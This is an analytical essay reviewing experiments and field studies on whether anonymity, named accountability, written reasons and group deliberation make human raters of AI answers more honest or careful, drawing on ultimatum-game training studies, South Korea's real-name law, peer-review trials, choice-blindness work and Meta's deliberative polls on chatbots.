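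The training groups saw a webcam picture in every round and the control groups didn't. Treiman and colleagues used the picture as a reminder, but it may have made participants feel watched. Participants might also have guessed that the researchers hoped to see fairness. Some may therefore have acted with an imagined observer in mind, and others with the AI's future users in mind. Nobody had to publish a name, so hiding names from the public wouldn't have prevented the change in behaviour.

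Chatbot raters face the same ambiguity. A woman who enjoys flattery might choose a blunt answer over a flattering one because she thinks a model shouldn't flatter teenagers. Telling raters to use only their own opinions, as Community Alignment did, discourages them from acting for the employer. But it doesn't settle whether they should choose the answer they would like to receive or the one they think everyone should get, since both choices reflect their own opinions.

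### Do people think about it first?

Participants may have rejected unfair offers as part of a careful plan to improve the AI or as an immediate reaction to being treated badly. WashU reports that the researchers hadn't asked them about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, cautioned that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

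In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three further experiments in which fairness conflicted with self-interest. The AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them, and some participants would make offers to it in a later session. A participant who accepted $2 out of $10 in the first session would keep the $2 and teach the AI to accept similar offers. In the second session, the participant could then offer the AI $2 and keep $8. A participant trying to earn the most money would therefore accept every low offer, but participants still rejected unfair ones.

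The researchers conclude that people training an AI were more inclined to follow intuition than to calculate. This is reasonable if careful thought means working out how to earn the most money. But someone could also think carefully, decide that an AI should refuse unfair deals, and accept earning less. A rejected offer alone doesn't show whether the person relied on intuition or careful thought. Written reasons might help distinguish the two, although people don't always know why they made a choice.

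Treiman and colleagues describe the result as people embedding their biases in AI, which makes sense if the system is supposed to earn as much as possible. But the refusal to accept a bad deal may be exactly what a developer wants to know if the system is supposed to learn human values.

### Which answer is the real one?

Suppose a man privately picks a chatbot's flattering answer about his business plan, but picks a candid one when he has to explain his choice to colleagues. On Kuran's view, the private choice reflects his true preference and the public one misrepresents it. Much of the research on social desirability assumes something similar. Blair and colleagues state that their model requires each person to have a single true value on a question, and that it doesn't cover people with no attitude or with "multiple truths". Assuming a single true value is natural when the question is whether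 someone sold a vote.

It is much less obvious for values. People often want something and also believe they shouldn't have it. A smoker who craves a cigarette can sincerely support a ban on smoking in restaurants. The man with the business plan may enjoy flattery, know that it is bad for him, and sincerely want chatbots to be honest. If so, his colleagues reminded him of a standard he already accepts rather than making him lie. This reading fits the idea, found in Mill and in Brennan and Pettit, that voters who have to justify a choice look for reasons others can share.

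The reason the man changed his answer helps decide between the two readings. If he feared losing his job, there is little reason to treat his public answer as his own standard. Similarly, few people would say that the extra 14 points of support for authoritarian rulers express what citizens believe on reflection. If he only wanted his colleagues' respect, it is harder to decide, because he may be trying to live up to a standard he shares or only pretending to.

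A developer could test whether a rater's answers reflect his own standards by varying who sees them. If he praises candour to colleagues who value it and flattery to colleagues who don't, he is probably telling each group what it wants to hear. If he praises candour to both groups, and still chooses it later when nobody is watching, it is much more likely to be his own standard. The second ultimatum experiment gives some evidence that people have such standards, since participants gave up money to make an AI fairer to strangers they would never meet. However, the sums were tiny, and participants may not have felt alone because of the webcam picture.

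People can pretend in private too, because they still care about their self-image. Even alone at his desk, the man might choose the candid answer because he dislikes the idea of needing praise. A developer could ask him separately which answer he would rather receive and which one the model should give to other people. He could then admit to liking flattery without recommending it.

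## Do anonymous people judge less carefully than people who must explain themselves?

Anonymity can make people more candid, but candid answers can still be careless. An anonymous rater might click through moral dilemmas while watching television, or reward the cruellest answer for fun. Most of the evidence comes from online comments, questionnaires and laboratory experiments, and it doesn't apply directly to AI training. For example, people who comment on news articles often want a reaction, whereas raters work for pay and usually have nobody to provoke.

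### Losing inhibitions or following the group

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) describes how people say and do things online that they wouldn't face to face. These can be benign, such as confiding a fear or going out of their way to help a stranger, or toxic, such as insults and threats. Anonymity is one of six causes Suler lists. The others are that people online can't see each other, don't have to face an immediate reply, imagine the other person as a voice in their own head, treat online life as a kind of game, and see fewer signs of authority. Raters working at home would still be unseen if their names were published, so publishing names would remove only part of what might loosen their inhibitions.

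The psychologist Suler rejected the idea that disinhibited behaviour reveals a person's true self. If a man is polite at work and vicious online, his self-control is as much a part of him as his anger. On this view, an anonymous rating isn't automatically more authentic than a signed one. But Suler based the theory largely on clinical observation, and in Cambridge Blog's *The online disinhibition effect 20 years later* (2016), he acknowledged that very few experiments had demonstrated the effect.

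The psychologists Tom Postmes and Russell Spears argued instead that when people can't see each other as individuals, they think of themselves more as group members and follow the group's norms more closely. Anonymity would then make people kinder or more vicious depending on those norms. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) describes older experiments that fit this account better than a general loss of restraint. Female students in hoods and oversized coats gave longer electric shocks than students wearing name tags, but soldiers gave longer shocks when they were identifiable. In another experiment, people dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks than people dressed in Ku Klux Klan robes.

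Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001), in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested the idea on 75 students, who discussed by computer how an overstretched hospital should cope. Beforehand, the students unscrambled sentences containing words about either efficiency or helping people. Some groups saw photographs of their members, and others saw only codes such as A1. After the discussion, each student privately wrote down the best solution, and two coders scored how much it favoured efficiency on a five-point scale. In groups without photographs, students given efficiency words averaged 3.70, and those given helping words averaged 2.51. In groups with photographs, students given efficiency words averaged 2.98, and those given helping words averaged 3.75. This difference runs in the opposite direction but could be due to chance.

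In a second experiment, only two members of each group of four read the efficiency words. The other two gradually used more such words during the discussion, but only in groups without photographs. They had apparently picked up the norm from their partners.

These experiments were small, with 21 groups in the first and 16 in the second, and other researchers have struggled to repeat several well-known results that relied on similar word tasks. Huang and Li combined results from 13 articles on online anonymity and found a small average effect on conformity (0.16). The effect was larger (0.33) when people couldn't see each other, but there was little evidence that hiding personal information, such as age or hobbies, had an effect.

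If Postmes and Spears are right, raters who discuss difficult cases in a chat channel, identified only by account numbers, might adopt the group's habits faster than raters who know each other.

### South Korea's real-name law

To make online debate more civil, South Korea began in July 2007 to require websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify the identity of anyone who posted, typically by national registration number. Sites didn't have to display real names, and most continued to show nicknames. The websites and the authorities could therefore trace who had written a post, but other readers usually couldn't.

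In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared posts on a large portal's political forum in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. The share containing swear words fell from 5.16 to 3.71 percent. Over the same months of the previous year, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 percent. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed, from 4.66 to 4.71 percent.

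The law doesn't seem to have made people who swore less likely to swear again. Of the 199 people who had sworn on the portal's forum in the month before the law, about 32 percent swore again in the following month, compared with 30 percent over the same period in 2006. The overall improvement may therefore have come mostly from changes in who posted and how often. Cho and Kim also note that most large sites had already verified their members at sign-up, and that existing members didn't have to do anything new. Publicity about the law, or fear of prosecution for libel, may have mattered more than any actual loss of anonymity.

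Later results were less encouraging. According to Poynter (2012), a Korean Communications Commission study found that the policy had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9 percent. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign, when some sites had stopped checking identities. Swearing or name-calling appeared in 18.1 percent of comments on sites that still checked and 11.5 percent on sites that didn't.

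Commenters on these sites could also log in through a social media profile that other readers could click on. Among people who did, 10.7 percent of comments contained abuse, compared with 17.0 percent among people who used other accounts. This might mean that people care more about how other readers see them than about a registration number in a company's files. But people who planned to be abusive may have avoided linking their profiles. A few prolific users also had a large influence on the results, since 71 people wrote almost half the comments on the sites that still checked identities. Among people who wrote no more than three comments, linking a profile made no difference.

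South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the law in August 2012. All eight judges thought it discouraged dissent by making people afraid of punishment (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). However, the court later upheld identity checks for message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

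Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name law also worsened the damage from a breach in which hackers allegedly stole the details of 35 million people from one internet company. An AI developer that stored raters' legal names beside their opinions on abortion or their government would create a similar danger, even if it never meant to publish the records.

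### A lasting alias

Someone who can discard an alias after each insult has no reputation to protect. Someone who has used the same alias for years does, even if nobody knows their legal name. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, therefore distinguish three properties that people often lump together as anonymity:

- **Traceability:** whether anyone can link a comment to a real person.
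- **Durability:** how hard it is to drop one identity and adopt another.
- **Connectedness:** whether a comment follows its author into other parts of life, such as work or family.

The news site Huffington Post changed its commenting rules twice, which helps to separate durability from connectedness. Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily create more accounts. The site then began to verify accounts through Facebook, but users could still appear under an alias. In June 2014, it moved its comments to Facebook's system, which showed people's Facebook names and pictures and could show their comments to their friends.

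Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments and measured the complexity of their language. Their formula adds points for long words and for words such as "because", "should" and "perhaps", and subtracts points for negations and expressions of certainty such as "absolutely". Many people stopped commenting after the first change, and the departure of trolls alone could have raised the average score. The researchers therefore followed 47,657 people who had commented before and after that change. These people's scores rose by 0.24 points, somewhat less than the gap of 0.32 an earlier study found between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. Scores fell again after the move to Facebook.

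This is the best field evidence that lasting aliases encourage more careful writing, but a comment can be full of words like "because" and "perhaps" and still be nonsense. The study also had no similar site without the changes for comparison, so other events could have influenced how people wrote.

The evidence about real names is even weaker. After the second change, Moore and colleagues could follow only 8,805 people, all of whom had already used their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. Many were presumably already recognisable, so a newly visible name may not explain why their comments became simpler. They may have been writing for their friends instead of other readers, or the new software may have encouraged shorter comments.

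In X's Community Notes programme, contributors use lasting aliases for work that is closer to AI rating. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. Anyone can look up the notes written under an alias. X says it uses aliases because they let people criticise their own political side without fear of retaliation, but this claim does not come from a trial comparing aliases with real names.

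Community Notes also shows how a record can distort judgment. New contributors earn the right to write notes by rating existing ones in ways that match the eventual outcome, so anyone who wants to write notes has an incentive to predict what others will think. The same problem arises when a developer scores raters' moral judgments against prepared labels. A lasting alias gives people a reason to protect their reputation, but how they protect it depends on what the organiser rewards.

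### Named people can be aggressive too

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, argue that people who attack a politician or company online often believe they are defending a moral standard, so they have no reason to hide, and their criticism carries more weight with a name attached. Supporters of real names, by contrast, often assume that people are ashamed of their aggression.

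Rost and colleagues compared anonymous and named commenters using 532,197 comments from a German petition website. Everyone who signed a petition had to give the site a name and address, but could choose whether to show the name publicly. The researchers measured aggression by counting insults, swear words and expressions of disgust. Among comments on the same petition, those with public names were slightly more aggressive, by about 2 percent on the researchers' scale. The difference was concentrated among commenters who mentioned unfairness and on petitions that involved controversy or scandal.

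Since people chose whether to show their names, the study can't establish that being named made anyone more aggressive. People who were angry and proud of it may have been more eager to show their names. The study also measured aggression by counting words, so "disgusting" counted as aggressive even when it described a cruel policy. Still, the results give little support to the idea that showing names reliably restrains people. A rater who considers a request immoral might choose a harsher refusal if others could see and applaud it.

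### Careless answers

Inattention is harder to spot in a rater's list of choices than abuse is in a comment section. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012), in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, tested whether anonymity makes people less attentive in three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate and increased satisficing. Satisficing means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of thinking about the question, typically by ticking the same box all the way down a page.

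An anonymous student may be less inclined to lie, but may also put less effort into answering. This complicates the research on social desirability bias, because researchers have often treated a larger number of embarrassing admissions as evidence of more honesty. Tourangeau and Smith's participants seemed to answer more accurately in private, but the research organisation knew who they were. People may therefore answer better when their responses are hidden from bystanders but the organiser knows who they are than when they are fully anonymous.

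Most paid raters are already in that position. People who vote on chatbot answers without logging in come closer to the complete anonymity that Lelkes and colleagues studied. College students may also have had less reason to concentrate than people whose income depends on the quality of their work.

Raters who answer carelessly at random narrow a majority but don't reverse it on average, whereas raters who hide their views out of fear can reverse it. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer a frank answer about a religious leader to an evasive one. If a random fifth of the raters choose by chance because they aren't paying attention, and the rest answer honestly, the frank answer still gets about 74 votes. If everyone pays attention but half of those who prefer the frank answer are afraid to say so, it gets 40 and loses. A developer can also catch careless raters with attention tests, but has no similar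 test for fear. It may therefore be worth accepting some carelessness to get honest answers when a question is dangerous for raters, but there is little reason to accept it when the question is whether a summary is accurate.

### When having to explain helps

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed many psychology experiments in which people expected to explain their judgments. They concluded that only certain kinds of accountability lead to more thorough and self-critical thinking. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment rather than whether they reached a particular one.

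These conditions make sense because they rule out easier options. People who know what their audience wants can simply agree with it, and people who have already committed to an answer can look for arguments in its favour. People in neither position have to prepare for objections from several directions, and the easiest way to do that is to consider those objections in advance.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, observed three responses to accountability. They asked people to give their opinions and list their thoughts on controversial political issues, and told some of them that they would have to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. People who knew the audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards it. People who didn't know tended to think in more complex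 ways, for example by recognising good points on both sides. But people who had committed themselves to an opinion before listing their thoughts became more rigid and defensive when they had to justify it.

An earlier experiment by Tetlock, *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), tested whether it matters when people learn that they must explain themselves. Participants judged a defendant's guilt after seeing evidence from a criminal case, with the incriminating evidence either first or last. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they saw first. This bias disappeared among people who learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained among those who learned this only afterwards. The early warning seems to have changed how people took in the evidence.

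Rating AI answers can meet these conditions or violate them:

| Condition | Likely to encourage careful thought | Likely to encourage conformity or excuses |
|---|---|---|
| The audience's view | The rater doesn't know which answer the reviewer prefers | The rater has worked out what the developer wants |
| What the reviewer assesses | Whether the rater read both answers and considered objections | Whether the choice matches a prepared label |
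| Timing | The rater knows about the review before reading the answers | The request for reasons comes as a surprise after the choice |

OpenAI's screening of labelers for InstructGPT tested whether they agreed with its researchers. This met the unfavorable condition in each of the first two rows of the table, so it was a poor way to encourage labelers to think independently about the company's standards.

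More thinking doesn't always lead to better judgment. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability helps when people make mistakes because they aren't concentrating, but not when they lack the necessary knowledge. A rater who has to explain a choice about a drug dose may try harder and still not know the right dose. Accountability can also make some mistakes worse. In another experiment, Tetlock and Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details, perhaps because they tried to use all the information they were given.

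People who must give reasons can also end up choosing whatever is easiest to defend. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson found that shoppers were generally more likely to choose a compromise between two extremes when they expected to justify their choice. Raters might similarly choose a cautious answer that presents both sides over a frank one, because few reviewers would object to the cautious answer. A model trained on those choices would learn to hedge, even if most users wanted a straight answer.

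Much of this research involved students who briefly expected to explain their judgments to a stranger. A rater who deals with the same vendor every day has more to lose and soon learns which answers the vendor wants. Conformity may therefore be a bigger problem in paid rating than in the laboratory.

### Signed and unsigned reviews

Academic peer review is more like rating than online commenting is, because reviewers assess someone else's work and have to give reasons. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The journal sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be identified to the authors, while the other stayed anonymous to them.

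Two editors scored the reviews from 1 to 5. Identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, and the trial was large enough to make it unlikely that identifying reviewers raises scores by more than about 0.2 points. The two groups also took about the same time and made similar recommendations. However, 35 percent of reviewers who would have been identified declined to review, compared with 23 percent of those who could remain anonymous.

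All of these reviewers had to explain themselves to an editor who knew who they were. The trial therefore shows that reviews hardly changed when people already accountable to one audience also became identifiable to another. It doesn't show that reviewers would be just as careful if even the editor didn't know who they were.

A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* (Walsh, Rooney and colleagues, 2000) had a somewhat different result. Signed reviews were slightly better, more polite and more likely to recommend publication. About a quarter of the reviewers refused to sign and were left out of the comparison, so the results apply only to people willing to be named. Reviewers who signed may have been more lenient because they dropped unfair objections, or because they held back fair ones to avoid making an enemy.

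For AI training, the refusals matter at least as much as the quality of the reviews. A junior doctor might decline to sign a critical review of a professor's paper because the professor could later affect the doctor's career. If raters with unpopular opinions or insecure jobs declined to take part for similar reasons, the remaining raters could be as careful as before but less representative.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

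If naming raters adds little, a developer might instead ask them for written reasons, as OpenAI has done when consulting the public. This helps only if the reasons people give are related to how they chose. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

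In a study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time, and often explained confidently why they had chosen the face they were handed.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people report it when the AI answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of the choices, they saw one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the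 50 didn't report any.

The most useful results are about what people wrote:

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9 percent |
| Reasons that matched the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5 percent |
| Reasons that matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21 percent |
| Only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5 percent |

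One participant preferred a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The screen then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

The 91 percent figure exaggerates how often people defended choices they hadn't made, since only about a fifth of the justifications clearly did so. A third of the justifications fitted the participant's original choice, which suggests those participants remembered it but hadn't looked closely at the screen or didn't want to complain. All participants had approval ratings of at least 95 percent on Prolific, and some may have worried that reporting an error would delay their payment. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either in their earlier responses or in a questionnaire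 afterwards. AI models classified the justifications, although Wu reports that someone checked every classification by hand.

The experiment shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the rater chose for that reason. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people missed a swap or noticed and kept quiet, because a training system records the same label either way. But an ordinary system records the rater's original click and doesn't secretly reverse it, so the experiment doesn't show that 91 percent of preference data is wrong, or even that any of it is.

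In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10 percent reduced one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of labels were reversed for a small model, and 33 percent for a larger one. Reversing the closest comparisons did much more damage than reversing the clearest ones. These results suggest that developers could easily overlook unreliable labels, but the experiment didn't measure how many labels are unreliable.

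People may be harder to fool about values than about unfamiliar AI text. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes made to their answers on moral and political questions. Many still defended a position opposite to the one they had taken, and in some studies their views later moved towards the altered answer. Asking raters to justify a hasty click might therefore strengthen an opinion they barely held.

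Wu's participants gave their reasons after choosing, which is when accountability helped least in Tetlock's experiments. No person reviewed those reasons, and software checked only that the text was in English and was long and varied enough. In a better test, raters would know in advance that an informed person will read and question their reasons. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. For example, a rater might write that an answer to a grieving widow should above all avoid deceiving her, and then read the two answers with this in mind.

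Having to explain a choice could distort some judgments. In *Introspecting about Reasons can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who had not. They may have relied on qualities that were easy to put into words. A rater might sense that a condolence message is cold without being able to say why, and choose a worse one that is easier to defend.

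### Names, records and reasons

Publishing names, keeping records and asking for reasons can all make people feel accountable, but they work in different ways. The *BMJ* trial comes closest to isolating the effect of being named, because both groups gave reasons and the editor knew who everyone was. Its results give developers little reason to expect raters to work more carefully just because the public can identify them. Mill's argument that people with power should answer for how they use it doesn't depend on names making raters more careful, but anyone who names raters for that reason has to accept that some people may refuse to take part.

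Records kept under aliases can reveal random clicking or sabotage if raters can't easily replace their aliases. Each alias should also differ from any the rater uses elsewhere, or a determined reader could connect them.

Asking people for their reasons has the strongest experimental support as a way to make them think harder, but reasons are expensive to collect. A developer could tell raters in advance that they will have to explain a random tenth of their choices to a reviewer whose opinions they don't know. Any choice could be picked, so raters might need a defensible reason for every one. If each explanation took five minutes, the rater who earns 50 cents per two-minute comparison would need only about 63 cents per comparison to keep the same hourly pay.

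Nobody appears to have tested these measures separately on people who rate AI answers. A developer could randomly assign some raters to use lasting aliases and others to use a new one for each session, and ask half of each group for reasons. It could insert factual errors into some answers to see who notices them, and repeat some comparisons weeks later to see whose judgments stay the same. It would also need to ask some raters the same questions in complete privacy. If unpopular opinions were much more common in private, the apparent improvement in care might partly be conformity.

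## Does discussion improve opinions or pull them toward the group?

Raters who explain their choices to a reviewer still have to think of every objection themselves. In a discussion, they hear other people's objections, perhaps from someone who has lived through a bereavement or an addiction. But they also learn what everyone else thinks, and may change their answers to fit in. Which effect is stronger probably depends a good deal on how organisers run the discussion.

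### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin's deliberative poll is one of the most thoroughly studied ways to organise such a discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of people on a set of proposals.
2. They send these people briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with one another checks the materials first.
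3. Participants meet, often for a weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups with trained moderators.
4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of competing experts, who answer them in front of all the participants. Small-group discussions and expert sessions alternate.
5. Participants answer the original survey again. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussion.

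Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, confirm that participants give their final judgments in confidential questionnaires. Organisers don't ask the groups to reach a decision, so that people can answer "free of social pressure to go along with the crowd". A woman who has defended romantic chatbots in front of her group all weekend can therefore change her mind on the last form without telling anyone.

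The questionnaires are confidential, but participants are not anonymous to the organisers, who have to match each person's answers from before and after the discussion. America in One Room, a deliberative poll, brought American voters to Dallas in 2019. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed the same people for more than a year afterwards and looked up whether they had voted. If a company held a poll about its own chatbot, an outside organisation could keep the questionnaires and give the company only the totals.

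Participants also learn a lot about each other. The lab's polls on AI have used an online platform that replaces the moderator with software that manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is abusive. But people talk by video, so others may see their faces and hear their views. That might matter more in some countries than others. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a poll on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A confidential final form does little to help someone who is afraid to speak honestly in the discussion.

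### What happened when people discussed chatbots

Meta has sponsored several deliberative polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one from October 2023 about how chatbots should treat their users. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. Organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 (39 percent) took part. Another 1,108 interested people formed the control group.

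The table gives the shift in support for each proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10, after subtracting the shift in the control group. A positive number means discussion increased support. An asterisk marks a shift that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if users aren't told | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
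| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if users are told | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Entertaining characters may say things some people find offensive | −0.41 | +0.11 | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| Assistants may say such things | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.47 | +0.44 |
| All chatbots may say such things if users are told | −0.65* | −0.15 | −0.23 | +0.33 |
| Unless told otherwise, chatbots should avoid surprising or offending people | +0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
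| Chatbots should offer friendship only, not romance | +0.32 | −0.43* | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Users who are told may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Users may interact with chatbots in any legal way, told or not | −0.04 | −0.23 | +0.07 | −0.25 |

Most of these shifts are small. On humanlike chatbots, they range from 0.19 points in Germany to 0.70 in Spain. On offensive answers, Spain moved 0.01 points on one proposal, and Brazil moved 0.65 points against another. On romance, the shifts range from 0.04 points in Brazil to 0.60 in Germany. Only five of the 36 shifts are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

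Support for humanlike chatbots that don't identify themselves fell by 0.69 points among Germans who took part in discussions, but it also fell by 0.50 points in the German control group, which had no discussion. Something else, such as news about AI or answering the survey twice, may have caused most of the change.

German participants' average rating of romantic use rose from 3.77 before the discussion to 4.31 afterwards, while the German control group's fell from 4.83 to 4.76. Since participants started out unusually hostile to the idea, part of the 0.60-point net shift may be a drift back towards the average rather than an effect of the discussion.

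Discussion didn't push the four countries towards one answer. Brazilians became less willing to let chatbots give offensive answers, while Americans seemed to become slightly more willing, though the American shifts could be due to chance. After discussion, between 73 and 78 percent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to offer friendship only, but majorities already wanted this beforehand. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions also count as considered judgments, because participants still held them after hearing counterarguments. This is reasonable, though an average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions.

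We can't tell from either group what uninterested people would have thought. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but two people of the same age and education can differ in how much they care about chatbots. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points from one survey to the next, so some may have changed their minds because they had tried a chatbot rather than because of the discussion.

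A second Meta forum, in November 2025, asked 319 Americans about glasses with a built-in AI. Its results show how discussion can produce opinions where people had none. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives these figures for a proposal to let the glasses watch the wearer's surroundings all the time and decide for themselves what to record:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% |
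| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% |

Opposition rose by 18 points while support fell by only about 2, so most of the rise probably came from people who had been undecided or in the middle, though we can't tell from totals how each person moved. Among those who gave an opinion, opposition rose from 63 to 76 percent. These are before-and-after figures with no control group subtracted, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

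Participants also raised exceptions during the discussions that a percentage would not show. They worried that the glasses would record strangers without consent, but some pointed out that automatic processing could help people with disabilities who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. A developer writing rules for such a product would learn more from that exception than from more votes against the proposal.

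### How a group can make its members more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against trusting group discussion in a 2002 article, *The Law of Group Polarization*. He argued that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans. "Polarization" here means this shift within one group, not two camps moving apart.

Suppose six raters lean slightly towards banning romantic chatbots, rating the ban 6 out of 10 on average. Each has thought of only two good reasons for it, but together they know five, and none of them knows anyone who has found comfort in such a chatbot. After an hour's discussion, everyone has heard all five reasons and almost nothing against the ban, and the average rises to 8 without any bullying. If some members also exaggerate their views to impress the others, the average will rise further.

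People can influence each other without discussion. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students estimated facts about geography and crime several times, and some could see other people's estimates between attempts. Their answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, yet the students became more confident. A rating screen that showed how other raters had voted could have the same effect, and the developer might mistake the growing agreement for growing reliability.

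The psychologist Joaquín Navajas and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2018. They asked several thousand people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. Averaging the answers of just a few groups was more accurate than averaging everyone's original answers.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain this. Lorenz's students saw numbers without reasons, so they had little basis for deciding whose estimate to trust. Navajas's groups could talk, so people could explain good methods and drop bad ones. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others.

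Improvement is harder to define for moral questions because there is no answer key to check opinions against. In a later study, Navajas and colleagues had groups of three discuss moral dilemmas and try to agree on how acceptable an action was. Groups that reached agreement often included someone who held a moderate view with high confidence. That person may have had the best reasons or may only have been the hardest to persuade, and a developer can't tell which from the agreement alone.

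### Looking for distortion in 21 polls

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for three kinds of group pressure in 21 deliberative polls. They checked whether members' opinions became more alike, whether the group moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moved towards the opinions its more advantaged members held at the start. They examined 2,601 cases, each covering one group's opinions on one issue, and scored all opinions from 0 to 1.

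| Possible distortion | Share of cases where it happened | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Members become more alike | 59.5% | Spread (standard deviation) falls by 0.013 |
| Group moves towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | 0.022 away from the extreme |
| Group moves towards men's initial opinions | 46.4% | 0.008 towards them |
| Group moves towards better-educated members' opinions | 44.7% | 0.013 away from them |
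| Group moves towards richer members' opinions | 48.5% | Almost none |

Groups became more extreme slightly less than half the time. The average person's opinion moved by about 0.2 on the scale, so people weren't ignoring the discussion. If Sunstein's account applied to all discussion, most groups should have moved towards the nearer extreme.

Luskin and colleagues think the design of the polls explains the difference. Organisers assign people to groups at random, which makes it likely that someone will disagree. They also discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion, and the group doesn't have to agree on anything. But the researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on what each feature contributes. One way to test this would be to run the same poll with and without a show of hands.

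The results don't rule out every kind of pressure. If participants felt they ought to sound balanced because the briefing and the moderator were balanced, they would move towards the middle and become slightly more alike, which is roughly what the table shows. Luskin and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that people weighed the arguments. They may well be right, but the wish to sound balanced could also explain it. Fishkin, a co-author, devised the method and has served as director or academic adviser for the polls, and fees from the "Deliberative Polling" trademark support his centre's research. A comparison by people with no connection to the method would be stronger evidence.

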